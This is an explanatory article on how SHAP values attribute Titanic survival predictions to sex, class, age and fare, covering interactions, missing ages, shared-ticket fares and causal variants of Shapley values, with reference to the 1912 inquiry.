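The interaction between two features is the sum of two cells in the matrix, so sex and class have an interaction of +0.438. The library's dependence plots for pairs already double the matrix values, so a dot at +0.438 in the plot corresponds to +0.219 in the matrix.

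These plots are easy to misread. The tutorial correctly explains that travelling in first or second class strengthens the advantage of being female, but it gets the pattern backwards when it describes the mirror image of the same plot. Kleinau and her co-authors tested their own tool, which draws interactions as gaps between curves, with five machine-learning experts. All five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

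### How much of the model is interaction?

The mean absolute values of the 16 cells over the 891 passengers add up to 5.25, of which 3.15 is on the diagonal. The remaining 40% comes from interactions. For Braund alone, the share is 39%. Sex and class are the strongest pair, with a combined mean of 0.62, followed by sex and age with 0.52. The 40% is a share of the total absolute contributions in log-odds, not the share of predictions that depend on interactions or the accuracy the model would lose without them.

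The tutorial's accuracy of 89.0% is for the same 891 passengers that its author used to train and explain the model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, trained XGBoost with its default settings on Titanic data and tested it on passengers held out from training. Their model averaged 81.2% accuracy over five random splits, although it had more features, including fare and port. The models differ, but the gap suggests that the tutorial's model memorised some individual passengers.

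SHAP values describe patterns the model has memorised as faithfully as real ones. A tree that isolates one unusual passenger by sex, age and family size produces an interaction in the matrix, even if that interaction would never help predict anyone else's survival. Some of the 40%, and some of the most extreme dots in the beeswarm plot, may come from memorised patterns. The tutorial's charts therefore support claims about this model, but are weaker evidence about what affected survival on the ship. Computing SHAP values for held-out passengers would show how the model treats new cases, and refitting it on resampled passengers would show which interactions are stable.

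### Pure, partial and full effects

A SHAP value includes a share of every interaction, while a main effect leaves interactions out. Fumagalli and colleagues place many explanation methods, including SHAP, on a scale according to how much of the interactions they include. For a single feature, they distinguish three amounts, shown here for the third-class woman under the marginal function:

| Effect | What it measures | Sex | Ticket class |
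|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | The change when the feature becomes known and nothing else is | +0.317 | −0.120 |
| Partial | The Shapley value | +0.276 | −0.160 |
| Full | The change when the feature becomes known last | +0.236 | −0.200 |

A feature's pure effect contains none of its interactions, its full effect contains all of them, and its partial effect contains an equal share of each, split among the features involved. Only partial effects satisfy the efficiency axiom, but they take the most computation, since a pure or full effect needs only two values of v.

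Interactions among three features widen the differences between a feature's pure, partial and full effects. Fumagalli and colleagues use the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that each average zero. If all three features equal 1, the pure effect of x₁ is 1, its partial effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and its full effect is 3.

The SHAP interaction matrix has no cell for the three-way term in this formula, so the term is spread across the existing cells, and the diagonal cell for x₁ comes out at 0.83 instead of 1. Braund's −1.149 is therefore not necessarily how much the model's output would change if its only information were that he was male. This matters for Titanic models with more features, since Fumagalli and colleagues found that fare took part in interactions among three or more features.

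Their example of a single prediction is a 49-year-old man who boarded at Cherbourg with an upper-class ticket and a fare of 56.93. These values match Sir Cosmo Duff Gordon in the Kaggle passenger table. The model correctly predicted that he survived. His sex and age lowered his predicted chance of survival, while his fare, port and class raised it substantially. Port and fare also had a positive interaction, meaning that together they raised the model's output by more than the sum of their separate effects. The pure effect of his port leaves out this extra amount, the partial effect includes half of it, and the full effect includes all of it. If this were the port's only interaction, boarding at Cherbourg would therefore look less important in a chart of pure effects than in a chart of full effects.

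A gap between pure and full effects shows an interaction only if the value function does not account for correlations, as is the case with the marginal function. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a model that multiplies three features by 2 and adds them up, without using a fourth. Each pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, and all four features equalled 1 in the case they explained. The marginal function gives the first three features 2 each and the fourth 0, whether the effects are pure, partial or full. Under the conditional function, the pure effect is 5.6 for each of the first three features and 5.4 for the unused one, because each feature predicts the others well. The correlations also make the full effects close to zero, since the last feature adds very little once the other three are known.

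## What do the attributions say about sex, age and fare?

The two-feature classifier relies on sex about twice as much as on class. Published models that also include age, fare and family size show whether sex still ranks above class.

### Six models compared

HSMA's *SHAP with XGBoost (Titanic Dataset)*, a tutorial from a British training programme for health-service analysts, trains an XGBoost model on 668 of the Kaggle passengers and explains its predictions for the other 223. In log-odds, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.87 for sex, 1.07 for class, 0.91 for fare and 0.85 for age, with cabin number fifth at 0.34. The model overfits, classifying 97.3% of its training passengers correctly but only 80.7% of the others.

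*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) explains a random forest built from a table of 2,179 people. That number is consistent with the table that includes the crew, without the rows missing age or fare. Mage's company blog post *How to interpret machine learning (ML) models with SHAP values* uses XGBoost with only four columns.

Two of the six models are logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a fixed coefficient and add up the results in log-odds. One is the model Mase and colleagues used for cohort Shapley, and the other comes from *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (2024). In such a model, a feature's SHAP value in log-odds is its coefficient times the difference between the passenger's value and the average. The "prediction terms" in the 2024 paper are the same amounts.

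| Source | Model | Features | Scale | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSMA | XGBoost | Sex, class, fare, age, family counts, port, cabin | Log-odds | Sex 1.87, class 1.07, fare 0.91, age 0.85 |
| *Examining interactions between features with SHAP interactions* | XGBoost | Sex, class, age, siblings or spouses | Log-odds, main effects only | Sex 1.41, class 0.81, age 0.68, siblings or spouses 0.25 |
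| Mage | XGBoost | Sex, class, fare, age | Log-odds | Sex, class, fare, age |
| Främling | Random forest | Sex, class, age, fare, port, family counts | Share of the total | Sex 0.479, class 0.185, age 0.142, fare 0.107 |
| Mase and colleagues | Logistic regression | Sex, class, age, fare, family counts | Variance of the probability | Sex, class, fare |
| *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* | Logistic regression | Sex, class, age, family counts | Log-odds | Sex, class, age |

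Sex ranks first and class second in all six. The amounts are comparable only within a row, but their ratios roughly show how far sex leads. The amount for sex is 1.7 times that for class in the first two rows and 2.6 times in Främling's forest.

Fare ranks above age in three of the models and below it in Främling's. In HSMA's model the two differ by only 0.07, so a different choice of background rows could reverse them. The SHAP values for age average −0.33 over the 223 passengers, an offset several times that gap. They would average about zero if the background rows resembled those passengers.

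Främling measured how much the values behind the ranking vary across 50 runs, each using 500 people drawn at random. The spread was 0.013 for sex and class, 0.010 for age and 0.007 for fare. The smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 0.035, more than twice the largest spread, so sampling is unlikely to change the order. The spread does not include the effect of retraining the forest on different people.

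Främling also calculated two alternative metrics. Permutation importance measures how much the model's errors increase when one column is shuffled. Contextual importance measures how much the output can change when one feature varies over its possible values and the others stay fixed.

| Measure | Sex | Class | Age | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.479 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.107 |
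| Permutation importance | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.152 |
| Contextual importance | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.156 |

Främling writes that all the methods agree on the order, but contextual importance puts class ahead of sex. Främling also calls SHAP's 47.9% for sex surprisingly high. Part of the gap between SHAP and permutation importance probably comes from the way the software scores the latter. In the paper's second data set, on incomes, permutation importance gives race a share of 7.6%, while the other two measures give it 0.0%. This suggests that even a useless feature receives a minimum share. The lowest permutation share in the Titanic data is 8.9%, for parents or children aboard. Subtracting it from every feature and rescaling raises the share of sex to 41%, closer to SHAP's 47.9%.

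Other methods differ more sharply from SHAP. For example, the sensitivity analysis in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) ranks sex below class, age and number of siblings or spouses aboard.

### Sex, by class and in childhood

The SHAP value for sex should vary with class, because in the raw counts from the Kaggle table, women's log-odds of survival exceeded men's by 3.9 in first class, 4.1 in second and 1.9 in third. *Describing model predictions, using SHAP values and SHAP interactions*, a second tutorial on the four-feature XGBoost model, reports a matching pattern. The interaction with class changes a woman's SHAP value for sex by between −0.6 and +0.9, and a man's by between −0.6 and +0.3. The values for women and men are closer together in third class, as in Braund's interaction matrix.

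Among children, sex made hardly any difference. These are the Kaggle passengers whose age is known:

| Age | Female survivors | Male survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or under | 19 of 32 (59%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Over 12 | 178 of 229 (78%) | 72 of 416 (17%) |

The gap in survival rates between female and male passengers is 2 percentage points for children and 60 for everyone else. The four-feature model reproduces this through an interaction between sex and age. The interaction is positive for boys, which offsets much of the disadvantage of being male, and negative for girls.

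A boy's SHAP value for sex can still be negative. It is −0.094 for Johnny D, the textbook's eight-year-old in first class. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* explains how this can happen with a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. Suppose that half the passengers are young, half are female, and the two are independent. The expected output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 0.5 for a male and 1 for a young passenger of either sex. Being male therefore lowers a boy's expected output by 0.25 if sex is considered before age, and by nothing if age is considered first. His SHAP value for sex is the average of these two effects, −0.125, although the model treats boys and girls alike.

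The forest's attribution to sex for Johnny D mixes this effect with a real difference. In *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, an earlier version of a chapter in the same textbook, being male lowers his expected output by 0.125 if it is the first feature known, but by only 0.054 directly after his age. Knowing that he is eight removes more than half of the disadvantage, but the forest still favours girls of eight over boys of eight, by more than the Kaggle counts justify.

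### Johnny D and Henry

The textbook also explains a prediction for Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling alone in first class. Both explanations come from the same random forest, which makes them a good comparison of a child with an older adult. The values below are from the tables in *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, in probability:

| Feature | Johnny D | SHAP value | Henry | SHAP value |
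|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | +0.253 | 47 | −0.060 |
| Sex | male | −0.094 | male | −0.127 |
| Ticket class | first | +0.025 | first | +0.159 |
| Fare (pounds) | 72 | +0.014 | 25 | +0.002 |
| Port | Southampton | −0.003 | Cherbourg | +0.051 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 0 | +0.003 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Prediction | | 0.422 | | 0.246 |

The base value for both is 0.235, well below the 32% of people in the table who survived. This is probably because the forest outputs the share of its trees that vote for survival, not an estimated probability. The chapter's text gives −0.091 for Johnny D's sex, but his values add up to 0.422 only with the table's −0.094.

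Age lowered Henry's prediction in all 25 orders. It has by far the largest value for Johnny D, but only the third largest for Henry, after class and sex. Their values for age are 31 percentage points apart, but their predictions differ by only 18, mainly because the value for first class is 13 points higher for Henry. First class on its own raises the expected output by 0.185 for either of them, but it adds only 0.085 for Johnny D once his age, eight, is taken into account.

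*Datasets and models* also reports predictions from three other models trained on the same seven features. The logistic regression puts Johnny D's chance of survival at 0.77 and Henry's at 0.43. A boosted-tree model gives them 0.66 and 0.31, and a support vector machine gives 0.22 and 0.18. The boy has the better chance in all four models, but the gap ranges from 4 to 36 percentage points. The two passengers also differ in fare and port, so the gap is not due to age alone.

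The effect of youth also depends strongly on class. *Break-down Plots for Interactions* counts survivors among the men and boys aboard, including the crew:

| Class | Boys, 16 or under | Men over 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 11 of 12 (92%) | 13 of 166 (8%) |
| All others | 22 of 69 (32%) | 306 of 1,469 (21%) |

If a model outputs these rates, the order of the features matters as much as it did for the two-year-old boy in second class. A second-class boy gets SHAP values of +49 points for age and +22 for class when we average over the two orders and replace each unknown feature with the average of matching males. A boy in another class would get a much smaller value for his age. Only twelve boys travelled in second class, so one more death among them would have lowered their survival rate by 8 points.

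An example in DALEX, an R package for explaining models, traces the effect of age in a random forest on similar data. The package sets everyone's age to the same number and averages the forest's outputs, which gives the marginal v(age). The average is 0.55 at age 2, 0.56 at age 4 and 0.52 at age 7. In the textbook's forest, the average is 0.505 at age 8, more than twice the base value.

The models' age attributions agree much less for young adults. In the logistic regression of *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, the first passenger is a young man in third class who appears to be Braund, and his age is the only feature that raises his prediction. In the four-feature XGBoost model, Braund's age of 22 lowers his prediction by 0.195. The logistic regression fits a straight line to age, so being younger than average always raises the prediction. XGBoost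 can raise it for children without also raising it for men in their twenties. In HSMA's model, the values for ages between 18 and 31 vary widely, with −1.01 for an 18-year-old, −0.25 for a 20-year-old and +0.01 for a 31-year-old. These passengers held different tickets, which may partly explain the jumps, but such jumps are also typical of an overfitted model.

### Ages that nobody recorded

One cause of the uneven pattern is the 177 Kaggle passengers with no recorded age. Of these, 52 survived (29%), compared with 41% of the passengers whose age is known. HSMA and the four-feature tutorial use data that lists all 177 as 28. Only 25 others were really 28, so about seven in eight of the passengers listed as 28 have no recorded age. Trees can isolate this group with two splits, one just below 28 and one just above. The dependence plot for age then has a dip at 28 that comes from the missing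 records rather than from being 28.

This affects the explanation for the first passenger in HSMA's held-out group. The row number identifies him as Halim Moubarek, a third-class passenger whom the Kaggle table lists as "Master", a form of address for boys. His age is missing, so the model uses an age of 28, which lowers his predicted log-odds of survival by 0.83. He was actually a child, and he survived. The SHAP explanation correctly describes the model's prediction, but it is wrong about the boy because it relies on the wrong age.

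HSMA also computed the values in probability, which changes how passengers rank. Another third-class male with a filled-in age of 28 has a value of −0.96 for age, larger in magnitude than Moubarek's −0.83. In probability, the other passenger's value is −0.103, smaller in magnitude than Moubarek's −0.134.

*Dealt with Miss Values*, a chapter on preparing the Kaggle data, lists other ways to fill in the missing ages. Using the mean only moves the spike from 28 to about 30. Random ages that preserve the overall distribution avoid a spike, but they spread 177 meaningless ages over the whole range, which weakens the real pattern, including the advantage of children. A third method predicts each missing age from the passenger's other columns. The filled-in ages then contain information about class and family, so the SHAP value for age includes some of the effect of those features.

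HSMA's data include an extra column that marks the filled-in ages. This lets the trees split directly on whether an age was missing, though they may still split on age. Mase and colleagues instead left out everyone with an incomplete record. *An example of recursive partitioning with Titanic data* counts 263 missing ages among the 1,309 passengers, so this removes a fifth of them. If the pattern in the Kaggle table holds, the people removed died more often than the rest.

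The textbook's table hardly has this problem. Its ages come from the website Encyclopedia Titanica and are missing for only two of its 2,207 people. According to RDocumentation, missing ages are replaced with the average, 30. Johnny D's and Henry's values are therefore better evidence about age than values from the Kaggle table.

### Fare and class share the credit

Fare has a small SHAP value for Henry too, and its contribution changes sign with the order of the features, as it does for Johnny D. Over the 25 orders, the contribution ranged from −0.032 to +0.070 and averaged +0.002. Class raised Henry's prediction in every order, by at least 0.121.

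The sign of a feature's contribution can change with the order in which features are added, as Johnny D's figures show. His first-class ticket alone raises the forest's expected output by 0.185 and his fare of 72 alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. Fare therefore contributes +0.143 before class and −0.087 directly after it, while class contributes +0.185 before fare and −0.045 directly after it. If these were the only two features, their SHAP values would be +0.070 for class and +0.028 for fare. In R4DS's *Example*, which adds the features in a single order, fare comes after age and class and contributes −0.046.

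*Break-down Plots for Interactions* explains that a fare of 72 is high for the ship as a whole but indicates a cheaper first-class ticket. The average first-class fare in this table is £89. A fare of 72 therefore counts against a passenger known to be in first class, but in favor of one whose class is unknown. Fare and class share credit as they did in the earlier example where fare copies class, except that real fares vary within each class. For the 26 people whose fares are missing from the textbook's data, fare does copy class, because the missing values were filled in with the average for each person's class.

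Class and fare can matter to the model even when their values are small. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, combined the two into a single concept called "wealth". In their forest, changing Johnny D's class could move his survival probability by 0.21, changing his fare could move it by 0.17, and changing both could move it by 0.39, slightly more than changing his sex (0.33). Yet class and fare have small influence values with opposite signs, which nearly cancel.

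Patil and Främling describe the model and the passenger as the textbook's, but that forest gives Johnny D a 63.6% chance of survival instead of 42.2%. One difference is that he boards at Cherbourg in their printout and at Southampton in the textbook. Främling's paper lists SHAP values for the same 63.6% prediction. They add up to 0.754, which is more than the prediction itself, so only their signs and order are usable. As in the textbook, age has the largest value and class is positive, but fare is negative.

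### What the fare column records

The fare column often gives the price of a ticket shared by several people. Tan (2025), in *Beyond the Iceberg*, noticed that average fares in the 1,309-passenger table were much higher than published ticket prices, and that families shared a ticket number and a fare. The four Allisons, a couple with two small children, each have a fare of £151.55, the total the family paid. Charlotte Cardeza's £512 ticket, the most expensive on the ship, also covered her son, a maid and a valet, and all four have £512 in their rows.

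Tan divided each fare by the number of people with the same ticket number. These are the average fares in pounds before and after:

| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, original | 65.47 | 15.25 | 9.10 |
| In a group, original | 109.14 | 29.06 | 21.67 |
| Alone, divided | 35.92 | 11.64 | 7.77 |
| In a group, divided | 38.04 | 11.11 | 6.39 |

In the original column, people in groups seem to have paid much more than people on their own in every class, but after the division the difference almost disappears. The rank correlation between fare and class, which compares only the order of the values, strengthens from −0.718 to −0.83. The average for people counted as alone falls from £65 to £36 in first class. Many of them must have shared a ticket with someone who was not a relative, such as a friend or an employer, so the fare column contains information about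 party size that the two family columns lack.

Dividing a ticket's fare equally is a simplification. Tan points out that the Cardezas' suite was at least eight times the size of the servants' cabin, so £128 each is too little for the family and too much for the staff. Counting the people on each ticket also requires data on all 1,309 passengers. The 891-row Kaggle table includes only three of the four people on the Cardeza ticket, so the same calculation there would give £171 each.

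Johnny D had no relatives aboard, and his £72 fare is above the £65 average for first-class passengers travelling alone in the original fare column. It looks cheap for first class only because group tickets raise the class average to £89. In third class, group tickets can make low fares look high. The Sage family's ticket cost £69.55 and covered eleven people, all of whom died. That is about £6 each, but each of them is listed with almost the same fare as Johnny D.

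The meaning of fare in a model therefore depends on the other features. Fare is mostly a substitute for class in a model without class, but when class is also a feature, fare adds information about the number of people on the ticket and the quality of the cabin. HSMA's 0.91 for fare combines both roles, which the SHAP values do not separate.

Tan tested the divided fare in a decision tree that predicted passengers' class, not their survival. The tree's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 95.7%. In a survival model, the divided fare would probably overlap with class even more than the original fare does, and party size would need its own column, such as the number of people on the ticket.

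### Findings that depend on the columns

Being female, travelling in first class and being a small child all raise the predicted chance of survival in these models, and the raw counts show the same pattern. The rank of sex is also stable, as long as only one column contains it. *Interactions plot*, from the documentation of Shapash, another Python package for explaining models, uses a Kaggle table with a "Title" column of entries such as Mr, Mrs and Miss. These titles reveal a passenger's sex, and "Master" also separates boys from men. If the trees split on title and never on sex, the two columns behave like class and the copied fare, so sex gets a value of zero under the marginal function and a share of the credit under the conditional one. To measure how much sex matters to such a model, an analyst has to treat sex and title as one feature.

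SHAP can give importance to a meaningless column. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) trained a random forest on Titanic data that included each passenger's identification number, and SHAP gave that number a clearly nonzero importance. The SHAP values describe the forest correctly, because it did use the number. A column with a different value for every passenger offers many places to split and makes memorising easy. The paper regards the result as a failure of SHAP because it holds that an uninformative feature should get no importance.

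The paper's remedy measures whether the identification number is useful as well as whether the forest uses it. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the rows, and the rows left out are called "out-of-bag". The paper calculates SHAP values on out-of-bag rows only and multiplies each value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging. Contributions that push towards the right outcome then add up, while those unrelated to it cancel out. With this method, the importance of the identification number disappears.

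The same check would be worthwhile for fare, the least stable of the three features. Its rank varies between third and fourth, its attribution for Johnny D has opposite signs in two forests, and it partly reflects how many people shared a ticket.

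## Do the attributions show why people survived?

If an analyst changes a third-class man's fare from £8 to £70, a model that uses fare will usually predict a different chance of survival. But the edit doesn't change where he slept or how far he was from a lifeboat. The Sage family travelled in third class with a listed fare of almost £70, and none of them survived.

Editing the man's record shows what changes the model's output. Patterns in the data show what predicts survival, and a high fare predicts it because it usually goes with a better ticket. Neither shows what would have changed the man's fate, which depends on how people reached the lifeboats. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations. These can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

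### A causal graph of the evacuation

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, even if everything else stayed the same. A simple graph for the *Titanic* has these arrows:

- Wealth affects ticket class.
- Ticket class and the number of people on the ticket affect the fare.
- Ticket class affects cabin position.
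- Cabin position, sex, age and the crew's orders affect whether a passenger gets a place in a lifeboat.
- A place in a lifeboat affects survival.

The graph leaves out a lot, such as the better cabins richer passengers could buy within first class, but it is enough to define three terms.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Ticket class confounds fare and survival, because a first-class ticket cost more and also put its holder closer to the boats. A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect, as cabin position does between class and survival. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, as class and party size both affect fare. Among passengers with the same fare, class and party size become related even if they are unrelated in general. For example, at a fare of £70, someone on a ticket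 for eleven people must have travelled more cheaply than someone travelling alone.

In this graph, no arrow leads from fare to the lifeboats. Fare predicts survival mainly because class affects both, so it loses most of its predictive value once class is known. The earlier example, in which every class has a single fare, shows the effect on SHAP values. If a model has only sex and fare, fare's value for the third-class woman is −0.192 under the conditional function. If the table also contains class, fare and class each get −0.0875. Fare's credit falls by more than half but still equals that of class, the variable that actually affected survival. The software divides the credit equally because it has no information about which column is the cause.

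A feature can also lose credit to a mediator. Class affected survival partly through cabin position, so if the table recorded every passenger's cabin position, adding that column to the model would take credit away from class. An analyst who saw the SHAP values for class shrink might wrongly conclude that class was unimportant. The SHAP values look the same whether the new column is a confounder or a mediator, and only the causal graph shows which it is.

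### The causal reading of marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, derive a causal meaning for marginal SHAP values from their distinction between facts about the world and a program's inputs. They use the do-operator. Conditioning on third class means selecting the passengers who travelled in it, whereas do(third class) means putting passengers there whatever their own ticket says. The program's inputs cause its output, and that is the only causal fact the calculation needs. Setting one input leaves the others with their usual values, so

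E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal value function.

The 0.264 for third class is therefore the result of an experiment that anyone can repeat on the classifier. The experimenter sets the input directly, so no hidden confounder can distort the result. This is a strong argument for using the marginal function when the question is about the classifier.

Janzing and his co-authors apply their argument only to the technical system of inputs and output. They say the output is not a property of the world outside that system, where the outcome may even be the cause of a feature. The shap library calls the marginal function "interventional", which refers to an intervention on a row of numbers. The argument doesn't support reading it as an intervention on passengers.

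Marginal SHAP values also capture only direct effects. If a model uses fare and ignores class, class gets a value of zero, even though class determined the fare.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the do-operator to the real features instead of the program's inputs. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

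where setting a feature also changes everything that the feature causes. Putting a passenger in third class thus lowers the fare as well. Each contribution has two parts. The direct effect is the change in expected output when the feature's value goes into the model and the unknown features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the unknown features respond.

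Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to include causal knowledge. They keep the conditional value function but average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. This satisfies all the Shapley axioms except symmetry. They give up symmetry because it forces an equal split between two columns with the same information, whereas a user who knows that one column determines the other may want to credit only the cause.

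The methods give different results for the third-class woman if the model uses sex and fare but not class. The figures below assume that class determines fare, and that sex and class are related only through common causes, so changing one would not change the other.

| Method | Sex | Ticket class | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.276 | 0 | −0.160 |
| Conditional | +0.291 | −0.0875 | −0.0875 |
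| Causal | +0.263 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Asymmetric, class before fare | +0.291 | −0.175 | 0 |

With the causal function, setting her class to third lowers the expected output from 0.384 to 0.264, and so does setting her fare to the third-class price. Whichever is set second adds nothing, so class and fare share the credit. The credit for class is entirely an indirect effect, since the model never uses that column. The asymmetric method always puts class before fare, so class gets all the credit.

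If the model uses class and ignores fare, the causal function gives fare an attribution of zero, because charging a passenger more would not move her to another class. Unlike the conditional function, it can therefore distinguish a cause from a by-product.

Heskes and his co-authors object that the asymmetric method does not distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. In their example, a model predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnea and does not use obesity. If a genetic predisposition causes both conditions, obesity should get no credit, because changing a person's weight would not affect the apnea. If each condition makes the other worse, obesity should get some credit. With no known order between the two, the asymmetric method gives obesity the same credit in both cases. The same problem appears on a small scale in the table above, where the asymmetric value for sex, like the conditional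 one, includes some credit for the better tickets that women held.

Asymmetric values can also change when a declared causal link has zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. For a case with output 1, each feature gets +0.25. If the user declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2, the asymmetric values become 0 and +0.5, while the causal values stay at +0.25.

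The choice of method can change which features rank highest. Frye and his co-authors trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For the asymmetric Shapley values, they required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses directly. About 3% of the accuracy was due to sex. That is substantial, since the model was right 85% of the time and always guessing the more common income group would be right 76% of the time.

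Heskes and colleagues tested the methods on an XGBoost model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and the causal values gave weight to both temperature and season. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal result because it seems closer to how people judge causes, but they had not tested this with users and accept that the asymmetric values can be better when there is a clear order in time.

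Both methods need causal knowledge from the user. Asymmetric values need a partial order of the features, which can be as little as "sex comes before everything else". Causal values need the same order, and the user must also decide whether a common cause explains the correlation within each group of features that has no known order. *shapr* (2025), which describes the R and Python package of that name, lists exactly these inputs. Both methods also need an estimate of how the features vary together, so they can take much longer to compute than marginal values.

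Even with a correct graph, both methods explain the model's output. If a model has learned a dip in survival at age 28 from the missing ages, a causal Shapley value for age includes the dip.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study how SHAP-style values can be misleading even when a model predicts perfectly well. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the equation

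G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

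Consider a glucose reading of 135. The equation gives these probabilities of diabetes:

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 133 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 66% |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 0.3% |

A large breakfast explains the high glucose reading without diabetes, and the prediction should take this into account. But the Shapley value of carbohydrate averages its contribution when nothing else is known, which is zero, and its contribution when glucose is known, which is negative for a large breakfast. The chart therefore shows high carbohydrate intake lowering the risk of diabetes, and a reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

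Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), changes how the other features enter the calculation. The importance of feature j in the context of S becomes

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and the usual Shapley weights combine these amounts. When someone sets glucose to 135 by intervention, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast says nothing about diabetes. Carbohydrate gets exactly zero. Glucose still benefits from the information about breakfast, because a reading is more informative when the doctor knows what the patient ate.

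In a second simulated example, the conventional values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes because the features also included blood sugar measurements. The cc-Shapley values restored the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. The conventional values gave one protein a mixed or even negative relevance for the target, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slightly positive relevance the protein has on its own.

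Causal Shapley values do not solve the breakfast problem, because they explain a model's output, and that output does fall as carbohydrate rises when glucose is held fixed. Martin and Haufe found that an adapted version of the asymmetric method handles the example correctly but becomes inconsistent when there are mediators.

Class and party size both affected fare on the *Titanic*, as diabetes and breakfast both affect glucose. If a coalition includes a fare of £70 but not class, adding a large party size makes third class more likely, which lowers the expected chance of survival. Part of the attribution to party size is then due to class. Setting the fare by intervention, instead of conditioning on it, would remove that part.

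Survival may also have affected which ages were recorded. Passengers with no recorded age died more often than the others, possibly because survivors could give their ages afterwards. If so, survival affects the column that marks filled-in ages, just as diabetes affects glucose, and a model that uses the column is partly predicting survival from one of its effects.

Users of cc-Shapley have to know the whole causal graph, with no hidden common causes, and fit two models for every feature and every context. More importantly for the *Titanic*, the method does not intervene on the feature whose importance it measures. Glucose, for example, has a high value although lowering a patient's reading would not cure diabetes. The method is therefore better at identifying what predicts an outcome, but it does not show what would have changed it.

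### Why third-class passengers died

The 1912 British inquiry into the disaster, under Lord Mersey, concluded that third-class passengers "were not unfairly treated", in a passage quoted by *Titanic Disaster*, a web page on the official casualty figures. Mersey attributed the low survival rate in third class to the passengers' greater reluctance to leave the ship, their unwillingness to part with their baggage, and the difficulty of bringing them up from quarters at the extreme ends of the ship. Mr. Harbinson, a lawyer for relatives of some of the dead, told the inquiry that it had heard no evidence of discrimination at the boats or of attempts to keep third class back.

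This conclusion is compatible with a large effect of class. Quarters far from the boats are a mediator, so Mersey was describing one way a third-class ticket reduced a passenger's chances. Reluctance to leave is harder to place on the graph, because the same people might have hesitated in a second-class cabin. The inquiry relied on testimony and did not try to separate these causes. Harbinson's statement also covers only what witnesses had said.

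*Titanic Disaster* uses the casualty figures to estimate how much of the difference in survival between classes came from the mix of women, men and children in each class. If only sex and age had mattered, 44.7% of first class and 36.3% of third class would have survived, a gap of 8 percentage points. The actual rates were 62.5% and about 25%, a gap of 37 points. The page attributes most of the difference between the classes to sex, but by its own figures sex and age together account for less than a quarter of the gap.

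Men in second class died at a higher rate than men in third. Yin, Richardson and Wang (2019), in *Multiplicative Effect Modeling*, examined 1,046 passengers with known ages. Of the men aged 25 to 57, 62.8% died in first class, 93.0% in second and 82.9% in third. Distance from the boats cannot explain why more men died in second class than in third, as a share of each class. Second-class men may have stood back more, or the officers near them may have enforced the orders more strictly, but these counts cannot distinguish the two.

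The lifeboats had room for many more people than survived. According to *Titanic Disaster*, the 18 boats that the crew launched could hold 1,084 people, and there were 534 women and children aboard, but only 711 people survived. Many early boats left partly empty, in part because women and children did not want to be lowered 65 feet to the water. A third-class woman's survival therefore depended mainly on whether she reached the boat deck in time and was willing to get in, and none of the tables include either fact.

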